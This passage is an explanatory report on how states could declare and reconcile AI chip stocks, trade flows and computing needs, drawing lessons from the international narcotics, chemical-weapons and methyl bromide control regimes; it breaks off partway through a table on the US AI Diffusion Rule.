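# Declaring and reconciling AI chips and computing power across national borders

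## What would states declare, and what would be compared?

Each state would declare how many advanced AI chips it expects to need, how many it holds, and how many it imports and exports. An international body, or the states themselves, would compare each report with those of the state's trading partners and look for the cause of every difference. Governments already do parts of this for narcotic drugs, certain chemicals and nuclear material, but no treaty requires it for AI chips.

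### AI chips and the units for counting them

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. An AI chip is a processor designed to do the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train and run large AI models. People in the industry also call it an accelerator or a data-centre GPU, after the graphics processing units that Nvidia's AI chips developed from. The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, cost $34,000 at release, and a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips.

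The number of chips is a poor guide to how much computing power a country has. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips in Epoch AI's count but over 66% of the computing capacity. More recent data in *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running index, show that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The computing power of these shipments doubled between the two quarters because the mix shifted towards more powerful models.

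Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing performance. Epoch AI compares them by their peak rate of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

US export rules use a different yardstick, total processing performance (TPP). The Compute Law Blog, an online guide to the rules, gives the formula:

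TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion of them a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000, roughly the H100's score. On 16-bit numbers, the same chip would perform about half as many operations, but the bit length would double, so the score would still be about 16,000. The Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US rules on dual-use exports, require the licence applicant to add up the TPP of every chip in a product that contains several. A server with eight H100s has a total of about 128,000.

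Both units measure arithmetic and leave out memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says Nvidia's H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory. Regulators know about this gap. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, opened case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China and Macau. Its rule set a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory (BIS 2026). Epoch AI now has an index that includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. States could avoid much of the trouble by declaring how many chips of each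 model they have and leaving the conversion for later, because a count of H200s will still be usable when the conversion formula is out of date.

### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia's engineers spend a year or longer designing a chip, then send the files that describe its physical layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For nearly all leading AI chips, that foundry is TSMC, which has most of its plants in Taiwan. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers, which takes hundreds of steps according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A packaging plant then cuts each wafer into separate dies and tests them. Some dies fail, so the number of chips can't be worked out from the number of wafers alone. There is a finished chip to count only after the plant joins the good dies to high-bandwidth memory, a fast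 type of memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and seals the parts into one package.

Chips are soon built into larger products. An assembler mounts the chip on a circuit board, the board goes into a server, and the server goes into a rack. Nvidia names Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron among its manufacturing partners in Taiwan. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 describes one such system, from the Blackwell generation, that joins 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors. A shipping document that lists "one unit" may therefore cover 72 AI chips.

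Several routes lead from there to the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes buyers who deal directly with Nvidia, buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or use resellers. The resellers get their stock from a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. The servers end up in a data centre, a building with the power, cooling and network connections to run thousands of them together.

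Somebody makes a record at nearly every handover:

| Event | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry and packaging plant finish the chips | Wafer orders, output and test results | The plants and the chip designer |
| An assembler builds the servers | Parts lists, serial numbers | The assembler and the server brand |
| A seller and a buyer agree a sale | Purchase order, invoice, statement of end use | Both companies |
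| The exporter applies for a licence, where the rules demand one | Application and licence, with quantity and end user | The exporter and BIS |
| The goods leave the United States | Electronic filing in the Automated Export System | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs |
| A carrier moves them | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | The carrier and the companies at each end |
| The goods enter another country | Import entry | That country's customs service |
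| The data centre takes delivery | Receiving report, inventory log | The warehouse or data-centre operator |

Governments hold only the records in the middle of this table. Companies hold the production records and inventory logs. The US government keeps its export filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons, and those filings cover only goods that leave the United States. When a server goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia, Taiwan has the customs record of the export, although US licensing rules may still apply to the server.

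Chips are harder to trace after the first sale. The reseller network consists of many small firms around the world, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that following the full paper trail of every chip through it would not be feasible. BIS cannot easily work out where chips are from its own files, which show cumulative shipments rather than what is in a building today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. The exception is a class of pre-approved foreign sites, the Data Center Validated End Users, whose operators must keep such logs and report twice a year.

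### Needs, flows and stocks

A state could declare its needs, its flows or its stocks, and each of these calls for different evidence.

A government might declare in advance how much computing power it needs, for example that its universities, companies and ministries will legitimately require 20,000 H100-equivalents next year. This is a forecast, so no record can confirm it at the time, but it can later be compared with other countries' export records. If those records show 35,000 H100-equivalents shipped to the country, either it badly underestimated its demand or chips are passing through it to other countries.

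Flows are what enters and leaves in a period. For a country that makes no chips, this means imports and exports, and a trading partner should have a matching entry for each. Customs records already allow rough estimates. Epoch AI used them, along with domestic production figures, to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

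Stocks are what a country holds on a given date, and no partner country has a matching entry to compare them with. Outsiders have to estimate stocks from company accounts, press reports and analysts' notes, and the quality varies a good deal. In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which rest on revenue that the company reports, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which rest on indirect evidence.

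Simple arithmetic ties stocks to flows:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Accountants call the result the book inventory, the stock that should be present according to the records. A country that starts the year with 40,000 chips, makes none, imports 8,500, exports 500 and scraps 1,000 should end it with 47,000. An inspector who finds 45,000 would need to ask about the other 2,000.

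### Reconciling two countries' records

Suppose country A records exporting 10,000 chips to country B last year, while B records importing 8,500 from A. Statisticians call such paired figures mirror statistics, and they routinely find gaps between them. Reconciliation means explaining the difference, which here is 1,500 chips.

Timing might account for 900 of them. They left A in late December and cleared customs in B in January, so A recorded them in one year and B in the next. Production and sales for the same quarter will not match either, because buyers usually get finished chips weeks or months after factories have made the main parts, as Epoch AI notes in its methodology.

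Classification could explain another 400. A's exporters declared 400 chips, while B's customs officers saw 50 servers with eight chips in each and filed them as computers. This effect can be large, judging by trade statistics for chips in general. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, calculates that the United States should be a net importer of around 15% of the world's chip output, given the size of its economy and its small domestic production. World chip exports in 2023 came to about $800 billion, but the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports. A likely reason is that many chips arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs services file under other headings.

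Transit can also cause a mismatch. Perhaps 120 chips that A recorded as exports to B passed through a free port there and went on to country C without formally entering B, so B has no record of them. Such hubs also distort the totals. UN statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that goes from one to the other counts as an export again. A buyer's address can also be a poor guide to where chips end up. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 estimates that 76% of the company's data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traces to end customers in the United States and Europe.

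That leaves 80 chips, or ten servers. A clerk may have mistyped a quantity, or a reseller may have given an address in B and sent the servers somewhere the licence did not allow. The second case is diversion, the movement of chips to a user, place or purpose outside their authorisation. The totals cannot distinguish between the two, so somebody has to check the waybills and serial numbers, and then perhaps inspect the building.

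Matching figures would not clear B of suspicion either. If B's importers copy the quantity from A's invoice onto their customs forms, the two figures will agree even if nobody opened the crates. If a smuggler legally imports 10,000 chips into B and later moves 2,000 of them out without declaring them, the records of trade between A and B will still match, and only a count of B's stock would reveal the loss.

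### Why anyone wants such accounts

The immediate use is enforcing export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed course several times, and the restrictions work only if chips stay where they are licensed to be. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS, exporters or independent auditors match each licence against the waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse log. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because smugglers can forge documents, and they expect it to catch mainly actors of low to moderate sophistication. If states did the matching, they would compare national totals and could also use the receiving country's import entries, which the exporter does not write.

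A second use would arise if governments ever agree to limit the training of very large AI models, because each will want proof that the others comply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start by locating the chips. States would report what they have, inspectors would confirm the reports or watch the factories, and monitoring would continue from there. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because a covert site may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Other proposals, such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would have companies report chip production or transfers to a registry.

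Such an agreement would need precise accounts. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This does not rule out such a run if the country also has undeclared chips. Running 5,000 of them for 90 days would supply 10.8 million chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart use a site with 5,000 chips as their example of a small-to-medium site that could join others in a covert run. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by more than 250 times that number.

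## How do drug and chemical treaties declare needs and match trade records?

Since the 1930s, governments have told an international body in advance how much morphine, codeine and other narcotic drugs their countries will need. That body, now the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), also compares the quantities that exporters and importers report. The system links limits on supply to these declared needs and covers nearly every country. Two other treaties each use one part of this approach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their trade in certain chemicals and an international secretariat matches the declarations. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, experts reviewed how much of a pesticide governments said they needed.

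### How the drug system began

According to the United Nations web page *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, nine narrower agreements preceded the convention, which is today's main drug treaty. Governments concluded six of them between 1912 and 1936, mostly under the League of Nations. Two of those six introduced the rules for declaring needs and matching trade records.

In the mid-1920s, factories were making far more morphine, heroin and cocaine than doctors prescribed, and smugglers could buy the surplus in countries with weak controls. The International Opium Convention of 1925 required an exporting government to see a certificate from the importing government before it let a shipment go, and a central board collected trade statistics. But an importing government could still approve as much as it liked. The 1931 Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution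 of Narcotic Drugs changed this by making annual estimates of need the limits on manufacture and import. A supervisory body drew up estimates for countries that sent none.

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) merged these arrangements into one treaty, which governments amended in 1972. By November 2024, 186 states had joined the amended version.

### What a government declares

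Each year, a government sends the Board an estimate for every controlled drug in each of its territories. The estimate covers the amount that patients and researchers will consume, the amount that factories will turn into other drugs, the stock the country should hold on 31 December, and the amount the government will add to its "special stocks". A country that makes synthetic drugs such as fentanyl also lists the number of factories and the output it expects from each. Countries that grow opium poppies give the area and location of the fields. The government must also tell the Board what method it used.

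For most drugs, Article 19 combines the figures like this:

total of the estimates = consumption + use in manufacture + additions to special stocks + the amount needed to raise existing stocks to the year-end target

If the country already has more than its target, the last term is zero. For synthetic drugs and opium, planned output replaces this sum if it is larger, so a country that manufactures mainly for export does not have to overstate how much its own patients will use.

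Two definitions limit what the accounts cover. The treaty counts a drug as consumed once a supplier has delivered it for retail sale, medical use or research, so morphine on a pharmacist's shelf has already left the accounts. The treaty defines special stocks as drugs a government holds for special government purposes, such as supplying the armed forces, and for exceptional circumstances. Governments report what they acquire for these stocks but not what the stocks contain, and the Board is not allowed to question the figures.

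### How the Board reviews the estimates

The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Board's 13 members, who serve as individuals. The Board can ask a government to explain or complete an estimate. It then confirms the estimate or, with the government's consent, amends it. If the two cannot agree, the Board may publish its own figure alongside the government's. In 2024, the Board reviewed and approved over 3,800 estimates and drew up another 380 itself, according to INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025).

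Many governments miss the deadline or send nothing. Article 12 then requires the Board to establish the estimates itself, as far as possible, and to work with the government where it can. The treaty gives no formula for setting them. In 2024, 33 countries across all regions were operating on estimates the Board had set. The Board also asks states that never joined the treaty for estimates.

Under this arrangement, a government gains no advantage by not declaring its needs. Its hospitals can still import medicines, but only up to a limit that somebody else has set and that exporting countries must respect. If the government thinks the limit is too low, it can submit its own figure at any point in the year.

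### How each shipment gets its papers

Drug exporters need permission for every single shipment. Under Article 31, the process runs as follows:

1. The buyer asks its own government for an import certificate, which confirms that the government approves the purchase.
2. The seller takes the certificate to the exporting government. Officials there check that it is genuine and that the shipment fits within the importing country's total for the year.
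3. The exporting government issues an authorisation that names the drug, the quantity, both companies and the period in which the shipment must take place.
4. One copy of the authorisation travels with the goods. The exporting government sends another directly to the importing government.
5. When the goods arrive, the importing government writes the quantity received on the authorisation and returns it.

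Both governments end up with a document about the same consignment, and the exporter knows how much arrived. Customs officers must detain any consignment that has no authorisation. Any country the goods pass through must also see a copy, and nobody may repack them there without its permission. Free ports must apply the same supervision as the rest of the country. These rules address several common reasons why two countries' trade statistics disagree.

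The Board has also built a digital system for exchanging the authorisations. A United Nations in Ukraine press release on the Board's 2025 report describes the system as a replacement for physical documents.

Governments then report totals to the Board. Import and export figures are due within a month of the end of each quarter, and figures for production, consumption, seizures and stocks are due by 30 June of the following year. The Board compares each exporter's figures with the importer's. It also compares the importer's total with that country's estimate.

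### One country's year in numbers

Take an imaginary country that makes no morphine. It expects its pharmacies and hospitals to need 100 kg next year, and a local factory to turn another 40 kg into codeine. It will start the year with 30 kg in its warehouses and wants to finish with 50 kg. It has no special stocks. Its total is:

100 + 40 + (50 − 30) = 160 kg

By the end of September, one foreign supplier has shipped 90 kg and another has shipped 75 kg, which puts the importing country 5 kg over its 160 kg limit. Neither exporting government has broken the rule, because each looked at its own shipments, and Article 31 forbids only exports that a government knows to be over the limit. The importing country's officials should have noticed, since they issued certificates for both suppliers. The Board can see the excess at the end of October, once it has both exporters' quarterly returns.

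The Board may now notify the exporting governments, which must then refuse to authorise any more morphine for that country until the year is over, with two exceptions. The importing government can send a supplementary estimate, which must cover both the excess and whatever else it needs. If its hospitals need 15 kg more, it must declare an extra 20 kg, including the 5 kg excess. An exporting government may also let a shipment through in an exceptional case, if it considers the drug essential for treating the sick.

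Suppose the importing government sends nothing and the year ends like this:

| | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | – | 30 kg |
| Imports | 160 kg | 165 kg |
| Supplied to pharmacies and hospitals | 100 kg | 95 kg |
| Turned into codeine | 40 kg | 38 kg |
| Stock at the end of the year | 50 kg | 62 kg |

Article 21 limits a country's combined manufacture and imports to the sum of what it used, within its estimates, what it exported, and what it needed to reach its target stock. Here, the limit is 95 + 38 + 20 = 153 kg. The country imported 165 kg, so the excess is 12 kg. This is 7 kg more than the 5 kg by which imports passed the total, because the country used 7 kg less than it had expected.

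The Board subtracts the 12 kg from the following year's total. If needs stay the same, the country may import 100 + 40 − 12 = 128 kg. Together with the 62 kg in its warehouses, this covers 140 kg of use and leaves the 50 kg reserve.

Matching trade records is a separate check. If the importing country had reported only 155 kg of imports against the exporters' 165 kg, the Board would ask both sides about the missing 10 kg. The returned authorisations should show which shipment accounts for the difference. If the 10 kg never arrived, the warehouses should hold 52 kg at the end of the year, and an inventory would help establish whether they do.

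### What the Board can do to a government

When a government's failures seriously endanger the aims of the treaty, the Board can ask for an explanation and propose confidential talks. It can then call for remedies or propose a study inside the country, but the government decides whether to allow the study and must approve any expert the Board sends. If all this fails, the Board can take the case to the other parties and to UN bodies. As a last resort, it can recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with that country. Such decisions need a two-thirds majority of the whole Board.

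These powers do not let the Board inspect a warehouse against a government's wishes or impose a fine, and it can only recommend an embargo. The notice about excess imports has more legal force because exporting governments must act on it, so the system relies on exporting countries to enforce the importing country's limit. The Board's country visits also depend on funding, and in 2024 it had to postpone them all because the UN was short of cash.

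### How well governments keep the accounts

INCB published these figures for the documents it had received by 1 November 2024:

| Document | Governments that sent it | Share of those asked |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for 2025 | 167 | 78% |
| Annual statistics for 2023 | 161 | 75% |
| Annual statistics for 2023, by the June deadline | 99 | 46% |
| All four quarterly trade reports for 2023 | 158 | 74% |

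Forty-two countries had still not sent a single quarterly report nine months after the last ones were due. Most countries with a large trade in narcotic drugs do report, so the reports cover more of the trade than these percentages suggest. An exporter's report also gives some information about an importer that doesn't report. The Board is more worried about the quality of the data, especially from major producing and manufacturing countries.

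Few countries seem to go over their limits for narcotic drugs. The Board contacted 18 about possible excess imports or exports in 2023, although only six had replied by November 2024.

Disagreements between trading partners are more common. The Board opened investigations with 32 countries over their 2023 narcotics trade and received answers from 21. The causes they gave were clerical and technical errors, medicines containing small amounts of a drug that were reported without being marked as such, and transit countries recorded as the buyer or seller. Some governments stood by their figures, so the Board followed up with their trading partners. The Board does not say what share of all shipments matched, so it is hard to judge whether 32 countries is a lot.

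The numbers are much worse for psychotropic substances, which include many sedatives and stimulants and are covered by a separate 1971 treaty. The Board identified 685 cases of discrepancies in the 2023 figures, involving 117 countries and territories. Of the 114 governments it had asked about the previous year's cases, 65 had responded. Governments assess their needs for these substances at the request of the Economic and Social Council, while the 1961 treaty makes estimates for narcotic drugs compulsory. In 2023, imports exceeded the assessment in 310 cases across 101 countries and territories. Some assessments are old, as 64 governments had not fully revised theirs for at least three years.

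All major traders now also require import and export authorisations for psychotropic substances. So paperwork for each shipment evidently does not guarantee that the annual totals agree.

### Does it stop diversion?

Diversion from legal trade can be rare even when the reported totals are messy. In the 1970s and 1980s, traffickers diverted large amounts of the less strictly controlled psychotropic substances, for which the 1971 treaty did not require authorisations. The Economic and Social Council asked governments to extend the requirement to these substances, and nearly all did. INCB knows of only one diversion of psychotropic substances from international trade in recent years, and credits the near-universal use of the controls. It is less specific about narcotic drugs, saying that governments operate the system of imports and exports "without major challenges".

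This is decent evidence that authorisations work, but the Board can count only the cases that somebody discovers, and it is judging a system that it runs itself. Traffickers who can make fentanyl cheaply also have little reason to forge an import certificate for morphine. Synthetic drugs made in illegal laboratories never enter a government's accounts, and they have become a larger part of the trade.

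The accounts also don't cover what happens after a drug reaches the pharmacy. INCB notes that misuse of prescription oxycodone has contributed to many overdose deaths over the past 20 years, particularly in North America. That oxycodone could pass every international trade check and count as properly consumed before anyone misused it.

Quarterly statistics show a shipment only after it has arrived, but governments have added an earlier check for the chemicals traffickers use to make drugs. An importing government can require notice of a shipment before it leaves, and 121 governments had formally done so by late 2024. Governments exchange these notices on PEN Online, an INCB platform, which gives the importing country a chance to object before the goods leave. In March 2025, authorities used it to stop three tons of a fentanyl ingredient, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl,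 according to United Nations in Ukraine.

### Do low estimates leave patients without medicine?

An estimate that is too high leaves room for diversion, but the more common complaint about the drug system is that estimates that are too low can keep medicine from patients. INCB measures use of opioid painkillers in standard daily doses per million inhabitants per day. It considers 100 to 200 doses inadequate and fewer than 100 very inadequate. In 2023, the average was 42 in Africa, 43 in South Asia, and 130 in Central America and the Caribbean.

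The world has enough raw material to supply patients with more morphine. In 2023, stocks of the poppy products used to make it increased, and manufacturers produced 178.8 tons of morphine. Only about 32.5 tons went directly to patients, and most of the rest was used for other purposes.

INCB (2026), in its annual report for 2025, says the disparity may result from estimates that do not reflect medical needs. For example, if many patients went without morphine last year because no hospital stocked it, the consumption figures omit the morphine they needed. A health ministry that uses those figures as next year's estimate will underestimate the need, and the estimate then becomes a legal limit on imports.

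Still, the limit itself probably does not cause most of the shortage. A government can raise its estimate during the year by sending a form and an explanation. INCB also lists economic and commercial interests, poor training and national regulations among the obstacles to buying and prescribing morphine. If doctors do not prescribe the drug, a higher estimate will not get it to patients. The Board contacted only a small number of countries about excess trade, which also suggests that the limit is not the main cause, but this evidence is weak because a country may stop buying when it reaches its limit. A low estimate probably often results from a weak health service, though it can cause a shortage when the service improves and nobody updates the form.

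### Matching chemical trade without estimates

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sets up monitoring of chemicals with both military and civilian uses, which it divides into three schedules. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

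Each member state declares how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each partner during the previous calendar year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, compares the figures. States do not declare how much they will need, and the treaty sets no ceiling on imports between members. It also doesn't require the importing and exporting governments to exchange papers for each shipment of these chemicals, so there is no equivalent of the returned drug authorisation.

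Under OPCW (2022) guidance for governments, a mismatch counts as a "transfer discrepancy" only if it is larger than the declaration threshold for the chemical, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. If one country declares exports of 100 tonnes and its partner declares imports of 80 tonnes, the OPCW does not count the difference, but it would if the partner declared 60 tonnes or nothing.

Even with this tolerance, most of the larger transfers fail to match. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a US research institute, gives the OPCW's figures for declarations covering 2019. States declared 1,603 transfers, of which 817 were above the thresholds. Of those 817, 581 (71%) showed discrepancies, involving 92 states. The Stimson Center describes the rates in previous years as similar. The problem has continued since then, and the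 OPCW's annual reports still gave it a separate section in OPCW (2022) and OPCW (2023).

Discrepancies arise partly because governments do not all report in the same way. The World Trade Organization describes guidance that the treaty's members adopted to reduce these discrepancies by harmonising how they report imports and exports. One government may collect figures from chemical companies while its trading partner uses customs records. A customs code often covers a whole family of chemicals, so an official can't always tell from the code whether a shipment contained the controlled one. Countries also have to decide how much of the chemical a mixture must contain before they declare it.

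Annual totals make discrepancies more common and harder to trace. Like the chips that left country A in December, a 45-tonne cargo of a Schedule 3 chemical that ships in December and docks in January can produce a discrepancy in both years. Officials could find the consignment quickly if they had the drug system's papers, but with only two annual totals they have to ask companies to search their files.

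Because the records for 71% of transfers don't match, a discrepancy is a poor warning sign of diversion. Someone who diverted a few hundred tonnes could expect the resulting gap to be one of hundreds, most of them probably clerical errors. The OPCW would have to clear up many of these errors before an unexplained difference stood out.

### Reviewing claims of need for a pesticide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers injected into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Millers and grain traders also used it on buildings and stored food. It damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. Governments could request exemptions for "critical uses".

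In 1997, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Decision IX/6 on a test for critical uses of methyl bromide. A use was critical if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative existed. The applicant also had to show that users were doing what they reasonably could to reduce the amount, that existing stocks would not suffice, and that research on alternatives was under way. Quarantine treatments and fumigation before shipment had a separate exemption.

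A growers' association typically took its case to its own government, which decided whether to include it in a national nomination. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, a group of specialists in crops, pests and fumigation, then examined the nomination and could recommend the full amount requested, a smaller amount or nothing. Governments made the final decision together at their annual meeting.

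The committee could reduce a claim by checking each part of it. Say a government asks for 150 tonnes because growers want to treat 500 hectares at 300 kg per hectare. The specialists find that another treatment works on 200 of those hectares. On the remaining 300, a less permeable plastic sheet would keep the gas in the soil longer, so 200 kg per hectare would be enough. The claim falls to 300 × 200 kg, or 60 tonnes. If the country has 10 tonnes in storage that growers could use, it needs only 50 tonnes of new production.

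The committee often recommended less than governments had requested, and the authorised amounts shrank as growers adopted alternatives. The process also involved value judgments, because what counts as economically feasible depends on how much extra cost a farmer should have to bear. Growers and environmental groups disagreed about that. Governments could not settle the first round of exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extra one in March 2004.

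The methyl bromide specialists also asked whether the user could manage with less of the chemical or with a substitute, and they could ask again the next year with new evidence about the alternatives. This is a harder question than the narcotics Board's usual one, which is whether an estimate matches a country's medical use.

### Features that make the accounts manageable

Drugs and pesticides get used up when a patient takes the morphine or a farmer releases the gas, so the next year's accounts can begin with a fairly small stock. A mistake in the estimate usually lasts for a year or so, as with the 12 kg in the example above. Nuclear material can remain in a country for decades, so nuclear inspectors need a different kind of bookkeeping.

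Officials can also roughly measure the need. For morphine, they can start from the number of patients. If 5,000 people with severe pain each need 60 mg a day for 90 days, the country needs 27 kg. People can still disagree about who should receive treatment and how many patients the clinics can reach, but doctors anywhere would recognise the calculation. Everyone also counts in kilograms of a named substance, and the strength of a kilogram of morphine stays the same, whereas a new chip model can be twice as powerful as the last. The methyl bromide specialists could similarly work from hectares and doses.

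Governments know who the lawful drug traders are because manufacturers, importers, exporters and wholesalers need licences unless they are state enterprises. Under the Single Convention, these traders must record each quantity they make, acquire or dispose of and keep the records for at least two years. When two national totals disagree, officials have a limited number of companies to call, and a company that cannot explain the difference may lose its licence. Officials have much more trouble finding out which of two declarations is wrong for chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which move through ordinary industrial trade, often in bulk and under broad customs codes.

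## Can a country's legitimate need for computing power be defined?

There is no agreed method for working out how many AI chips a country needs. Unlike morphine, AI chips have no standard dose or fixed group of users. A hospital can use them to read X-rays, a company to run a chatbot, an army to design weapons, and a developer to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day. An owner can switch between these uses in an afternoon. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) also lists uses that need not involve AI, such as generating graphics and solving optimisation problems.

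Estimating a country's legitimate need requires working out how much computing power it would use and deciding which uses are acceptable. Governments will often disagree about what is acceptable, since one country's ordinary research project may look like a military programme to its rival.

The amount is also hard to define, because it depends on price, ambition and software. A ministry that would buy 5,000 chips at $25,000 each might well want 8,000 at half the price. A government that wants to train its own frontier model needs tens of thousands more chips than one that adapts a free foreign model. Better software reduces the computing power each task needs, but it also makes new tasks affordable. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged about 4% of what OpenAI did for a comparable model, although thin profit margins may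 explain part of the gap. They expected developers to respond by building larger models rather than buying fewer chips.

### Two estimates for one country

Take an invented country that plans to open 200 megawatts (MW) of new data-centre capacity next year. Its officials could estimate how many chips that power would support:

H100-equivalents = (new power × share for AI) ÷ (overhead × power per chip) × performance per chip

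Overhead is the building's total power use divided by the power that reaches the servers. Most of the difference goes on cooling. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts (kW) once its share of the server is included. For newer chips, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a US think tank, gives figures of up to 130 kW for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or 1.8 kW for each of 72 chips. Its conversion makes one GB300, a later Blackwell chip, worth about 3.8 H100s. The other figures here are invented, but all of them are plausible:

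| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 200 MW that opens on time | 50% | 100% |
| Share of that power for AI chips | 30% | 80% |
| Overhead | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Power per chip | 1.3 kW (H100) | 1.8 kW (GB300) |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 3.8 |
| Estimated need | 16,500 | 281,000 |

The high estimate is 17 times the low one. The choice of chip and the share of power that goes to AI each change the result by a factor of 2.7.

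Published figures can be just as sensitive to such choices. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, puts the power use of 320,000 H100s or equivalent chips at no more than 0.2 gigawatts (GW). That is at most 625 watts per chip, less than the 700 watts an H100 can draw by itself, so the figure must either leave out servers and cooling or assume more efficient chips. With the 1.3 kW per chip and the overhead of 1.2 used above, 320,000 H100s would need about 0.5 GW.

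The officials could instead start from the work that the chips would do. Suppose 10 million residents use AI assistants. These process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses. The number of chips is then:

chips = (users × tokens per user per day × operations per token) ÷ operations one chip completes per day

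An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If it averages a fifth of that rate, it performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

In the low case, each person uses 10,000 tokens a day on a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. In total, this takes 10²² operations a day, or about 290 chips, which the officials double to 580 to cover busy hours. In the high case, assistants carry out long tasks by themselves, so each person uses 200,000 tokens a day on a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token. The same calculation, including the doubling, gives 46,000 chips.

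| Use | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 600 | 46,000 |
| Hospitals, universities and ministries | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Training | 500, to adapt a foreign model | 32,000, to train a large model in 90 days |
| Total | 2,100 | 83,000 |

The larger training figure is for a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s that average 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Most of the 40-fold gap between the totals comes from different assumptions about how people will use assistants and whether the government wants a large model of its own, and past consumption would be little help in predicting either.

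The two methods also count different people's needs. The workload estimate covers residents, while the power estimate includes chips whose owners would rent them to foreign customers. For example, CSIS cites projections that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3.5 GW by 2027, with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leasing 628 MW. A Malaysian official could reasonably count the leased capacity as a national industry's need, while an American official might see it as Chinese demand.

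A government that wants a higher estimate can also announce more data centres. CSIS describes a proposed 4.75 GW campus in Brazil and several gigawatts of projects in the Gulf, most of which were not yet under construction. A reviewer would have to judge which plans are credible.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States published a rule that gave most countries an allowance of computing power. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained shut out, as did Macau. The roughly 150 countries in between, among them India, Poland, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, got a cap and several ways around it:

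| Route for countries in the middle group | Limit, in approximate H100-equivalents | Did the chips count towards the national cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country for 2025–2027 | Yes |
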